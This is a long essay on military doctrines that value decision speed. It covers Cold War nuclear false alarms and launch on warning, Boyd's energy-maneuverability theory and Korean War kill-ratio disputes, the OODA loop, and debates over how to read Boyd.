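# Military doctrines that prize decision speed, from the OODA loop to hyperwar

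## Two views of fast decisions in war

In military thought, decision speed is how quickly a force notices what is happening, chooses a response and carries it out. Since the 1970s, some officers and analysts, most of them American at first, have argued that the side that decides faster wins, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. The idea started with fighter combat. Ground forces took it up in the 1980s, planners of military computer networks in the 1990s, and advocates of military AI after that. In the 1980s, some computer scientists and arms controllers saw fast decisions about nuclear weapons as a danger. They feared that a leader with a few minutes to act, and only computer displays to go on, might start a war by mistake.

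### Basic terms

A *decision cycle* is the repeated sequence of noticing a situation, acting on it and noticing the result. Figures that Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) gave their colleagues in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* imply that the American missile warning system went through such a cycle about twelve times a day in the first half of 1980. When satellites picked up heat that might come from a rocket motor, duty officers at the command posts held a "missile display conference" to work out what it was. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that analysed the warning data, thought a threat possible, more senior people joined a "threat assessment conference" and ordered first steps to protect the forces, while radars supplied fresh evidence. Nobody had ever called the next level, a "missile attack conference", which would include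 the president. In those six months, 2,159 conferences were routine and 69 concerned possible threats to North America.

*Tempo* is the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions, relative to its opponent. Repairing vehicles counts towards it as much as driving them. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps tactics manual, gives the example of a team that takes two days to return a damaged vehicle to action. In its effect on the enemy, that team is slower than one that does it overnight.

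A *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield President Reagan proposed in March 1983, would have needed an unusually demanding kill chain. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, listed what its software had to do: warn of an attack, determine its source and likely targets, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to sensors and weapons, control each weapon, and judge whether each shot had worked.

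The last set of terms describes people's role in a weapon's actions. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a *human on the loop*, a person supervises and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody is involved in the individual action. Three versions of a scheme by the physicist Richard Garwin illustrate the difference. The scheme was for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) recounts that Garwin preferred to fire about 50 missiles unarmed and arm them in flight by an encrypted command, which keeps a person in the loop. He also discussed missiles that fly armed unless someone sends a command to disarm them (on the loop) and missiles that are irrevocably armed at launch (out of the loop). These labels describe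 only the flight, because national leaders would first have had to judge that a massive attack was under way. A weapon can have a person in the loop at one step of its kill chain and nobody at the next, so the labels mean little unless the step is specified.

### The nuclear critics

A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. Borning wrote that satellites could detect its burning motor within seconds and deliver processed data within minutes, and that radars could detect the missile within 15 minutes. The remaining time had to cover the conferences, the president's decision, the transmission of orders and the launch. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive sooner. The Pershing II, which NATO stationed in Western Europe, gave Soviet leaders 12 minutes or less, though specialists disputed whether it could reach the command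 centres around Moscow.

Missiles had become accurate enough to threaten hardened silos, so a country that did not launch inside that window might lose its land-based force on the ground. If it launched on warning, the attacker's warheads would explode on empty silos. The alternative was to "ride out" the attack and retaliate once there was no doubt that it was real. American officials never formally declared a launch-on-warning policy, but they kept the option open. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, told Congress that the forces were operationally geared for it.

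Critics objected that launch on warning depended entirely on the warning system never being wrong. Phillips, in *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*, argued in 1981 that the policy could only make an accidental war more likely, since both the computers and the human reactions to alerts were unreliable. Schaefer, in *Launch On Warning*, compared a serious error in the warning system to the total failure of a heart pacemaker, multiplied by millions.

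They had recent evidence from 9 November 1979, when simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. The usual explanation is that someone loaded the wrong tape. But after months of testing, NORAD staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and their commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

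The alarm of 3 June 1980 is better understood. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the timings that follow. In less than two minutes Strategic Air Command had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. Twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's command centre began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screens, which took their data by another route, showed nothing unusual, and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Officers ended the threat assessment conference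 32 minutes after the first false display. (Borning has the alert cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds. Brown's figure, from an internal account written within days, looks the safer one, but Hart and Goldwater also found that every command post had rejected the data within minutes.)

A failed chip had caused the false alarm. It cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and sat in a machine that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, the machine constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Three days later it happened again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

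During one of these alerts, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The call came in November 1979 according to the National Security Archive, but on 3 June 1980 according to Kimball (2019).

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, and Borning, a critic, agreed. Officers caught the error because the procedures gave them enough time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning, and because in a period of relative calm they were ready to believe that it was. Borning was concerned that in a crisis they would be less willing to dismiss a warning. The other side might also see bombers starting their engines and raise its own readiness, which American sensors would then detect.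 Nobody had tested, or could test, the two warning systems with both countries on high alert at once. GAO, the congressional audit office, testified in 1985 that NORAD's false events had continued despite repairs. A 1984 Scientific American article on nuclear command and control raised the possibility that some uncertainty would remain however good the equipment and however well trained its users.

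The best-known false alarm of the period was still secret when these critics wrote. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled five American missile launches and rated the alert at its highest level of reliability. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Satellite radar operators had seen no missiles, but his instructions were to go by the computer readouts. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) he recalled that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting, and that he knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened. In *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017), he put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. A six-month investigation traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds. The account relies heavily on Petrov's memory, but it bears directly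 on launch on warning, because he became sure only when no warheads arrived, and a government that means to fire before impact cannot wait for that.

The critics also questioned whether the software could be relied on. Parnas, who had worked for years on programs for military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from the panel advising on computing for Reagan's missile shield. In his experience, large programs became reliable only through testing under realistic conditions and repair in the field. He argued that the shield's software could have neither, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear attack, and the battle would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program and probably too quickly for anyone to intervene. Other computer scientists rejected his conclusion and expected new testing methods to make up for the lack of realistic tests. Borning, who worked with the group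 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, saw a milder form of the same problem in the warning systems already in service, where people had less time to check the computers' output as data grew and deadlines tightened.

### Time as something to take from an opponent

Officers who wrote about conventional war started from a different problem, which was that their opponent also needed time to think. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1997), a revision of a manual first published in 1989, says that a force can manoeuvre in time as well as on the ground, by working at a faster tempo than its enemy. *Being Faster* puts it more bluntly: "if speed is a weapon, so is time." It is worth denying the enemy an hour that it would have used to dig in, bring up reserves or understand what was going on.

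Both groups thought that haste makes people decide badly. The Marine Corps wanted to force it on an enemy, while the nuclear critics wanted to spare both sides from it. Their disagreement stems largely from who suffers from the resulting mistakes. A battalion commander who misjudges an attack because he had too little time mostly harms his own force, but a Soviet leader who misjudged a radar screen for the same reason could have destroyed American cities. The Pershing II gave the Soviet leadership less time to decide, and Soviet spokesmen responded by threatening to adopt launch on warning, although their defence minister denied in March 1983 that they were doing so. Mistakes on the ground are also easier to reverse, since a commander can often correct a poor order in the next decision cycle, whereas nobody can recall a missile that was irrevocably armed at launch.

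### What "speed" can mean

Writers on the subject use "speed" to mean three different things. *Faster movement* means that crews, vehicles or missiles cover the distance sooner, as the bomber crews did when they ran to their aircraft in June 1980. *Faster decisions by people* means that someone reaches a judgement sooner, as the Strategic Air Command controller did when he alerted those crews in under two minutes. *Decisions made by machines* means that software makes the choice during the action, within rules that people set beforehand, as the missile shield's software would have done when assigning weapons to targets. A faster aircraft doesn't reduce its commander's time to think and may increase it, since he can wait longer before committing the aircraft. Automation can remove human thinking during the action altogether. An argument that holds for one kind of speed therefore needs separate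 evidence before it can be applied to another.

*Relative speed* compares a force with its opponent, while *absolute speed* is the time on the clock, which determines whether a person can check a decision before it takes effect. To outpace its opponent and still leave room for that check, a force needs a decision cycle that is shorter than the opponent's but longer than the time a person needs to check what the sensors and software have produced. A headquarters that issues its orders in six hours against an enemy that takes twelve easily meets both conditions. The conditions conflict only when the opponent's cycle becomes nearly as short as the check. The force can then stay ahead only by dropping the check or by moving it earlier, to when someone writes the rules that the machine will follow.

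Relative speed therefore raises the question of whether, and when, the faster side wins in combat. Even some Marines doubt that it always does. The Marine Corps Association's *Adapt or Die* criticises *Warfighting* for treating time only as a matter of being faster than the adversary, and for neglecting how long a conflict lasts, when opportunities open and in what order events occur. It cites the writer Robert Leonhard's view that a force can also exploit a slow rhythm. Absolute speed raises a question about control, namely whether anyone can catch an error in time. Launch on warning was an extreme case of this second problem, because a missile's flight time set the deadline, regardless of how quickly the other side's leaders decided. The success of quick headquarters over slow ones, at a pace of hours or days, is weak evidence for making decisions too fast for any person to check.

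### The doctrines in order

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot, developed his version of the decision cycle, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), from the mid-1970s. The US Army adopted the AirLand Battle doctrine in 1982, and the Marine Corps published *Warfighting* in 1989. Network-centric warfare, the idea that forces could gain speed by sharing information, took shape around 1998. In 2017 the retired general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain described "hyperwar", in which human decisions almost disappear from the loop. At about the same time, some Chinese military writers were discussing a "battlefield singularity", a point at which human thought can no longer keep pace with combat. The US military AI strategy of 2026 is the most recent document in this tradition.

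## Fighter combat and the origin of the speed argument

Boyd's argument about speed began with the question of why one fighter aircraft beats another. He flew F-86 Sabres in the Korean War, arriving on 27 March 1953, four months before the fighting ended. Hankins (2018), a historian, points out that Boyd shot down no aircraft and never fired his guns in combat, though the press has often called him an ace. According to MiGFlug's *Energy-Maneuverability* (2026), he always flew as a wingman, whose job was to guard the leader. In the late 1950s he taught at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where he reportedly had a standing bet that he could start with any pilot on his tail and be behind them within 40 seconds, or pay them $40. In the 1960s he and the mathematician Thomas Christie worked out a way to compare fighters that did not depend on who was flying them.

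### Energy-maneuverability theory

The theory treats a fighter as a store of energy. A pilot can trade height for speed by diving and speed for height by climbing, so engineers combine the two into *energy height*, which is the altitude plus V²/2g, where V is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second at an altitude of 5,000 metres has an energy height of about 8,200 metres, the altitude it would reach if it could convert all its speed into height.

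Trading one form for the other leaves the total unchanged. To add to it, the engines must produce more thrust than the drag takes away. The rate at which energy height changes is the *specific excess power*:

Ps = V(T − D)/W

V is again the speed, T is the thrust, D is the drag and W is the aircraft's weight. Thrust minus drag, multiplied by speed, gives the spare power, and dividing by weight makes heavy and light aircraft comparable.

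Suppose a fighter weighs 100 kilonewtons (a mass of about ten tonnes) and flies at 250 metres per second with 60 kilonewtons of thrust and 40 of drag. Its specific excess power (Ps) is 250 × 20/100, or 50 metres per second. The pilot can climb at 50 metres per second without slowing down, or stay level and accelerate by about 2 metres per second every second. A hard turn requires more lift, which increases drag. If the drag rises to 80 kilonewtons, Ps drops to −50, and the pilot must give up 50 metres of height each second or lose speed. When Ps is zero, the pilot can hold the turn without losing height or speed.

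If an opponent at the same speed and height has a Ps of 40 in level flight, the first aircraft gains 200 metres of energy height on it in 20 seconds. At another speed, the opponent may have the advantage. In *Energy-Maneuverability Theory*, Boyd (1965) therefore used charts that covered a range of speeds, heights and load factors (lift as a multiple of weight). By comparing the charts for two fighters, a pilot can see which conditions he should fight in and which he should avoid, and a designer can see what a new aircraft would have to improve.

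Ps describes an aircraft performing one manoeuvre at one speed and height. It does not show how long the aircraft takes to switch from a left turn to a right one, or whether the pilot has seen the enemy.

### The Sabre and the MiG

On these measures the Soviet-built MiG-15 was the better fighter in Korea. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* quotes Boyd as saying that it could out-climb and out-accelerate the F-86 in all flight conditions. It was also better in sustained turns and, in some conditions, in the sharpest turns it could make briefly. Yet the final report of the US Far East Air Forces claimed ten MiGs for every F-86 lost, and in 1977 Boyd put the figure at 11. American pilots were generally better trained and more experienced, but Boyd did not think this could explain so large a margin.

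Boyd found his explanation in two features of the F-86 that Ps leaves out. Its bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls made the aircraft respond "just like power steering in a car". A pilot who notices a move sooner, and whose aircraft responds to the stick sooner, can begin a second manoeuvre while his opponent is still countering the first. After several exchanges, the opponent is reacting to manoeuvres that have already ended. F-86 pilots already knew that the canopy and controls helped them. Boyd added the argument that both features let them complete a decision cycle faster, and that this left the MiG pilots disoriented.

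Later writers have lowered the kill ratio that he set out to explain. Thomas McKelvey Cleaver, one of several whose revisions Robinson collects, calls the original figure propaganda. By 1952, according to Cleaver, the Air Force accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even if nobody had seen the MiG crash or explode, or its pilot eject. A Sabre that got home did not count as a combat loss, even if it never flew again. Officially the Air Force lost 224 Sabres, only 110 of them to the enemy, and the Russian historian Igor Seidov found the remainder suspiciously large. The table compares the claim of ten to one with figures from Cleaver, the Air Force officer Walter Kross, the historian Kenneth Werrell, and Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, who wrote a book comparing the two aircraft.

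| Estimate | Period or opponent | MiG-15s lost per F-86 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Far East Air Forces, final report | Whole war | 10 |
| Kross (1985) | To December 1952 | 4.9 |
| Kross (1985) | Last six months | 20 |
| Werrell (2005) | Whole war | 8.2 |
| Werrell (2005) | 1953 only | 13 |
| Dildy and Thompson (2012) | Whole war | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson (2012) | Two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
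| Dildy and Thompson (2012) | All other MiG-15 units | 9.1 |
| Cleaver (2019) | Whole war | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The highest of the revised totals is more than five times the lowest, so none of them deserves much weight. Another historian, Michael Napier, refused to offer a corrected figure. Sabres fought only MiG-15s, while the MiGs also had to fight ten other types of aircraft, including the bombers they were there to stop.

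Dildy and Thompson's figures for each type of opponent are more informative than their totals. The Sabre did more than six times better against ordinary units than against the two elite divisions, although both flew the MiG-15. The canopy cannot explain that difference, because the Americans had it in both cases. The controls might explain a little of it, because the Americans received more F-86Es and F-86Fs as the war went on, and these had more responsive hydraulic controls than the earlier F-86A. But early in 1952 the Soviet Union also withdrew the two elite divisions as whole units and sent in inexperienced ones, whose pilots had no veterans to learn from.

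Before Boyd, the standard explanation was training and experience, and it looks stronger now. Taylor, in *MIG Operations in Korea*, a report for the US Air War College, still accepted the ten-to-one ratio and attributed it to earlier combat experience, a good gunsight, rapid-firing guns and aggressive tactics. Other causes had little to do with dogfighting. Seidov found that between January and August 1952, the two replacement divisions suffered almost half of their losses during take-off or landing, when Sabres waiting above their airfields dived on them. At very high speeds, the MiG-15 could also flip into a spin without being hit. A 1955 University of Chicago study noted that many Sabre pilots had received credit for MiGs at which they never fired.

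Boyd flew in Korea when the air war was at its most one-sided. He arrived just after a large increase in the number of Sabres and three weeks after Stalin's death, as the Soviet Union was beginning to withdraw its MiGs and its remaining pilots were avoiding risks. Kross says the Russian pilots left in January, which would mean Boyd faced even weaker opposition. He flew 29 missions according to Robinson and 22 according to MiGFlug, when a normal tour was about 100. A year before Boyd arrived, James Jabara, one of the leading Sabre aces, had told a Royal Air Force audience that the Americans were losing one jet for every MiG-15 they shot down.

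Robinson takes the collapse of the kill ratio as evidence against Boyd's model, since a real advantage in the decision cycle should have produced lopsided results. That goes slightly too far. If the MiG was better in climb, acceleration and sustained turns, and the Sabre still came out a little ahead against the best Soviet pilots, something must have offset the MiG's advantages. The Sabre's canopy and controls may have helped, as may its gunsight and pilots. Boyd's explanation fits a small advantage reasonably well, but he had offered it to explain a rout.

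### From fast manoeuvres to fast decisions

Boyd denied that the idea had come from Korea. In the early 1980s Spiller, of the US Army's staff college, sent him a critique arguing that the theory rested on the Korean air war and that classified information might undermine it. Boyd replied that the idea came from flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, prototypes that competed in 1974 to become the Air Force's new lightweight fighter. *John Boyd, Conceptual Spiral, and the meaning of life* (Richards, 2013) adds another source, a small NASA contract that Boyd took after retiring to explain why piloted simulators gave different results from mock combat in the air. Korea was still the most prominent example in his 1978 briefings, and journalists and strategists repeated it for decades. A lower kill ratio therefore doesn't contradict Boyd's account of where he got the idea, but it does remove much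 of the evidence that persuaded other people.

The NASA work led to Boyd (1976), *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat*, a 24-chart briefing dated 4 August. According to the analysis group Air Power Australia, Boyd originally wanted only to settle the relative importance of turn radius, turn rate and similar measures. His answer was the *fast transient*, a quick change from one state of flight to another. Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010), a commentary on the briefing, quotes his definition of it as the ability to "both lose energy and gain energy more quickly while outturning an adversary".

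Until the late 1960s designers had concentrated on gaining energy, but losing it can also help a pilot, because a slower aircraft can turn more tightly. At the same load factor, halving the speed cuts the radius of the turn to a quarter, provided that the wings can still produce the lift. A pilot with an enemy close behind him can brake hard in a turn so that the pursuer, still fast, flies wide or overshoots. Braking leaves the pilot slow and vulnerable, so he needs to regain speed before the enemy comes back. He therefore wants to switch within a few seconds from a strongly negative Ps to a strongly positive one.

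So far the argument concerns machines, and an engineer could test it by timing them. On the next chart Boyd generalised it. To win, he wrote, "we should operate at a faster tempo than our adversaries" or inside their time scales. This would make one's own side appear ambiguous and so "generate confusion and disorder". His closing line, "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives", applied to waging war as well as air combat. Slightly East of New, though sympathetic to Boyd, remarks that he moved from engineering to strategy in two charts, and asks what the "quickest rate of change" could mean outside air combat, the only setting for which he had defined it precisely.

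In the later briefing *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd reworded the chart so that the aim became getting inside the adversary's OODA loop. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) lists the cases in which Boyd had noticed the same thing: the Sabre, the two prototypes, Israel's raid on Entebbe in 1976, and Germany's defeat of France in 1940.

### From aircraft to minds and armies

Extending the argument from aircraft to pilots' minds mixes two of the kinds of speed distinguished earlier, faster movement and faster decisions. Hydraulic controls make the aircraft turn sooner after the pilot moves the stick, but they do not help him decide. The canopy lets him see the enemy earlier, but he may use the extra time to think longer. Neither feature shows that the Sabre pilots decided faster, and a kill ratio cannot show it either, because it measures aircraft losses rather than decision times.

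A defender of Boyd could reply that training speeds up decisions. Experienced pilots recognise a situation sooner, so the poor results of the inexperienced Soviet units would support his theory. This is plausible, but veterans also shoot more accurately, keep formation and know when to disengage. Separating these effects would require measuring pilots' decision times independently of whether they won. Otherwise, a defender could explain any victory by assuming that the winner had the faster cycle.

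There is even less evidence for the claim about confusion. Boyd held that MiG pilots lost because they could no longer make sense of the fight, but a pilot caught by a Sabre while landing may have understood his situation perfectly well. Erich Hartmann, the German fighter pilot officially credited with 352 kills in the Second World War, mostly attacked opponents who had no chance to become confused. Robinson describes his method as "See – Decide – Attack – Reverse, or 'Coffee Break'". Hartmann watched an enemy until he was confident of surprise, attacked from very close range and left. If the enemy noticed him first, he broke off and waited. He regarded dogfighting as a waste of time. He was extremely fast relative to his victims, who had hardly started a decision cycle when he fired, but he achieved this by taking as long as he liked over his own decision.

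In a dogfight, the pilot who sees the enemy also decides what to do and moves the controls, and he learns within seconds whether it worked. In an army, different people do these things, often far apart, and a commander who decides in half the time gains little if his orders, fuel and ammunition arrive no sooner. An army can also refuse to fight, as the MiG pilots did on most days when they faced the Sabres. Their task was to stop bombers, and in Cleaver's judgement they did prevent the Americans from bombing at will throughout North Korea. Even if Boyd was right about why one side won the duels, a commander could not have inferred from his explanation whether winning them was enough.

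Later students of Boyd have moved away from the simple version of the speed argument. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, follows two of them, Frans Osinga and Ian Brown, in treating tempo as only one of several ways to disrupt an opponent. This makes the theory a more believable account of war but takes it further from the fighter evidence, which concerned quick changes of manoeuvre. Boyd himself looked for support in military history, from the Mongols to Napoleon and the guerrillas of the twentieth century, in *Patterns of Conflict*, which had reached 185 slides by December 1986.

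## How the OODA loop is meant to defeat an opponent

Boyd retired from the Air Force in 1975 and spent the next twelve years extending his argument from fighter pilots to whole armies, through briefings that he kept revising. He published almost nothing, as Hankins points out, so establishing exactly what he claimed means relying on compressed slides and the recollections of people who heard him speak. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018) reproduces the August 1987 slides, one of 19 versions that the book's editor, Grant Hammond, had seen.

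### Observe, orient, decide, act

The OODA loop is Boyd's version of the decision cycle. To *observe* is to take in information about the surroundings, the opponent and one's own force. To *orient* is to work out what the information means, using experience, training, cultural habits and, Boyd added, genetic inheritance. To *decide* is to choose a course of action, which Boyd regarded as a hypothesis about what would work. To *act* is to carry it out, which tests the hypothesis and produces something new to observe.

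Suppose a tank commander hears engines behind a wood. In last month's fighting the enemy always sent scout cars ahead of an attack, so he assumes these are scout cars, decides to stay hidden and tells his crews to hold their fire. Ten minutes later heavy tanks drive out of the wood. He heard the engines correctly, and staying hidden made sense if only scouts were coming. His mistake was in orientation, and going through the same steps faster would only have led him to the same mistake sooner.

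### The diagram of 1995

Boyd used the term "OODA loop" for about 20 years without writing down a definition. The usual picture of the loop, four arrows in a circle, comes from other people. Boyd drew his own diagram for "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a four-slide briefing of 28 June 1995 that he called "the big squeeze". A printing error cut off part of his diagram in the 2018 book, but Air University's *Errata* has the complete diagram.

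Outside information, unfolding circumstances and the effects of one's own actions all enter through observation. Arrows marked "feed forward" then lead through orientation and decision to action, as in the simple loop. Feedback arrows run back to observation from both decision and action, so a commander can notice that a plan will not work before anyone carries it out. Boyd put five elements inside orientation, all of which influence one another: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis". By "analyses/synthesis" he meant taking familiar ideas apart and recombining them to fit an unfamiliar situation.

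*The OODA Loop and Lean*, from Slightly East of New, describes two more arrows, both marked "implicit guidance and control", that run from orientation straight to observation and to action. The arrow to action bypasses the decision. For example, a driver who sees brake lights ahead starts braking before she has compared alternatives, because years of driving have tied the sight to the response. Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd, thinks a force in combat should act like this most of the time. In *Boyd's OODA Loop (It's Not What You Think)*, Richards (2018) quotes Boyd's reason, which is that a force that relies on unspoken understanding loses less time than its adversary and suffers less from friction, the many small things that go wrong in war.

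The arrow to observation means that people's beliefs steer their attention. A commander who expects an attack from the north sends his patrols north. They quickly confirm the attack if he is right, but if it comes from the south, he may not find out until it arrives. Expectations also affect how people interpret the evidence they collect. In June 1980 the American duty officers dismissed the false missile data partly because they did not expect an attack. In a briefing that Slightly East of New (2026) reproduces, Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the focus of the main effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act.

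### From confusion to collapse

*Patterns of Conflict* contains Boyd's argument for why any of this should defeat an enemy. He spread it over a dozen or so slides that repeat one another with variations, but the chain of causes is fairly clear:

1. One side goes through its loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity" than the other.
2. Its actions become ambiguous. The opponent forms a picture of what is going on, but the pattern behind that picture has already changed.
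3. The opponent keeps expecting one thing and having to respond to another. Boyd called these differences *mismatches*.
4. The opponent's commanders become disoriented. They over-react to some threats and under-react to others, and they take longer to respond to anything.
5. Fear and mistrust spread. Units stop working together and become what Boyd called "non-cooperative centers of gravity". The force loses its cohesion, and then its will to resist.

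Boyd distinguished several degrees of confusion. *Disorientation* is the mismatch between the events people observe or expect and those they must react to. *Surprise* is the disorientation that comes from seeing extreme change in a short time, and *shock* is a paralysing form of it. On a later slide he replaced surprise and shock with *overload*, meaning more threats than a person can cope with.

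Speed is only one way to start the chain. Boyd's account of the Mongol invasion of Khwarezm, in Central Asia, in 1219–20 depends at least as much on deception. The Mongols had fewer troops than their enemy and split them into widely separated columns, which normally lets a defender beat the columns one at a time. In Richards's slides, the ruler of Khwarezm gets only rumours, propaganda and terror from every direction, and cannot tell what is happening. Richards also adds menace to the chain, which is sensible because an opponent can live with ambiguity for a long time if nothing threatens him.

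A force can also confuse itself. Boyd held that variety and rapidity lengthen the opponent's response time, while harmony and initiative shorten one's own, because subordinates who share an outlook need fewer orders. He thought the greatest weakness of blitzkrieg, the German method of deep attacks by tanks and aircraft, was the difficulty of keeping up the tempo and holding the attack together while repeatedly shifting the main effort.

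The claim that speed confuses an opponent is stronger than the claim that confusion makes the opponent collapse. If one side changes its positions every four hours and the other side's reports take six hours to arrive, the second side's map is always out of date. But that doesn't have to cause panic. A garrison with food, ammunition and orders to hold needs very little information to stay where it is and shoot at whatever comes near, and for a defender that may be enough. To make confused units collapse, an attacker usually has to threaten something they can't do without, such as their supplies or their line of retreat. Boyd seems to have understood this, since he kept returning to the enemy's communications, command posts and supply centres.

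### France in 1940

Boyd's first list of examples in *Patterns of Conflict* includes "Blitzkrieg vs. Maginot Line mentality (1940)", a reference to the fortifications along France's border with Germany. He divided the campaign into two phases, and Germany began the first with fewer forces than the Allies. On 10 May it attacked the Netherlands and Belgium, and the British army and some of the best French units advanced into Belgium to meet what they took to be the main attack. The main German armoured force came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, further south, and crossed the river Meuse. It reached Abbeville, near the Channel coast, on 20 May, cutting off the armies in the north. Their evacuation from Dunkirk began on 26 May. Germany had the larger force by the second phase, which opened on 5 June, and its troops entered Paris on 14 June.

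Boyd credited the result to a German style of command that repeatedly got inside the Allies' loops. He quoted the German general Günther Blumentritt: "each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage." Under the principle of commander's intent, a superior set the aim and left the method to his subordinates. Officers had trained together and needed few explicit orders. Commanders stayed near the front, and good radios let them shift the main effort quickly.

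The fighting at Sedan, where German infantry crossed the Meuse on 13 May, fits this account well. *The Breaking Point* (Doughty, 1990) describes French commanders who began to organise a counter-attack that evening but launched it only the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing the river.

Historians broadly accept that the French reacted slowly, but disagree about how much of the defeat this explains. *Strange Victory* (May, 2000) emphasizes intelligence. Allied leaders misjudged where the main attack would come, while German planners had studied how the Allies were likely to respond. If this account is right, the most damaging mismatch existed before the attack began, and German tempo mattered because it left the Allies too little time to recover from their mistake.

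Frieser (2005), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, disputes that the German army had a blitzkrieg doctrine in 1940. Most of its divisions marched on foot. He attributes much of the victory to Allied errors and to improvisation by a few commanders, above all the tank general Heinz Guderian, who advanced further than his superiors wanted. Those superiors were so nervous about their own success that they halted the tanks more than once, most famously outside Dunkirk on 24 May. The pace of the advance therefore disoriented German headquarters as well as French ones, and Boyd's theory doesn't explain why only the French army collapsed.

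Boyd's slides include another cause. He quoted the historian Cyril Falls, who wrote that German dive-bombers badly unsettled troops who had never faced them, especially in the weaker French divisions. Boyd took this as an example of moral effect, his term for effects on courage and trust. But inexperienced troops may flee from bombs no matter how quickly their generals make decisions.

Boyd listed 12 successful blitzkriegs, including France, and five unsuccessful ones. He sorted the campaigns by result but recorded no measure of their tempo. He counted Germany's 1941 invasion of Russia as a success and the winter of the same campaign as a failure. The list shows that fast armoured attacks have often worked, but not whether disorientation was the reason or how often slower attacks succeeded in similar conditions.

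### The dispute over how to read Boyd

Frans Osinga, a Dutch fighter pilot, argued in his 2005 doctoral thesis against the popular version of Boyd's theory, in which the side that completes its cycle sooner wins. He presents Boyd's work as broader and deeper than "rapid OODA looping". Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, goes further and writes that Boyd never claimed that going through any loop more quickly gives a decisive advantage. Osinga and Richards both treat orientation as most important. The side that understands the situation better can predict what its actions will do. It can keep the opponent occupied with something expected, wait for the right moment, and then strike very fast somewhere else.

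Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* gives an example of how the slower side could win. Side B has a faster loop than side A, but B has misread the situation, so its quick actions help A. Threats then seem to B to appear without warning. B becomes anxious and confused, and A can exploit this until B panics.

Boyd's words only partly support Osinga and Richards. On the slide that introduces the loop, Boyd recommended operating at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better still, getting inside the enemy's loop. Near the end of *Patterns of Conflict* he wrote of "repeatedly rolling-thru OODA loops", which Richards plays down as an isolated instance. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was still describing a linear sequence of four steps in 1989. Richards grants that Boyd informally described the loop much like the popular circle in his briefings.

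Boyd taught the simple loop for more than a decade before he drew the complicated one, so later readers did not invent the simple version. But he does not seem to have believed that speed was enough by itself, since he almost always paired it with concealment and irregularity. Hammond takes "rapidity" in Boyd's work to include knowing when to slow down. INFORMS's *Agility wins* (2010), an article for business analysts, calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an oversimplification and adds that Boyd knew bad decisions made quickly are no advantage.

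The two versions differ on what a commander should do when he is unsure what he is facing but could know more in ten minutes. Under the popular version he should give the order now, while under Osinga's and Richards's he should often send out a scout and wait. The better choice depends on how quickly the situation is changing and how serious a mistake would be, and neither version specifies these.

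### Objections

The British officer Jim Storr, whom Osinga and Richards both quote, denied that armies have an OODA loop. By his figures, a division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and apparently 24 to carry it out. If it had to finish one loop before starting the next, it could respond to events only every 36 hours, yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr explained this by arguing that armies observe, orient and act all the time but decide only occasionally. He concluded that the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle was "deeply flawed".

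Richards replies that Storr has refuted a loop that Boyd never put in his slides. In Boyd's 1995 diagram, the arrows run in several directions at once, and action can follow from orientation without waiting for a decision. This is a good answer to the claim that armies take the four steps in turn, but a weaker defence of "getting inside" an opponent's cycle, because if an army has no cycle in the ordinary sense, its opponent has no cycle time to beat.

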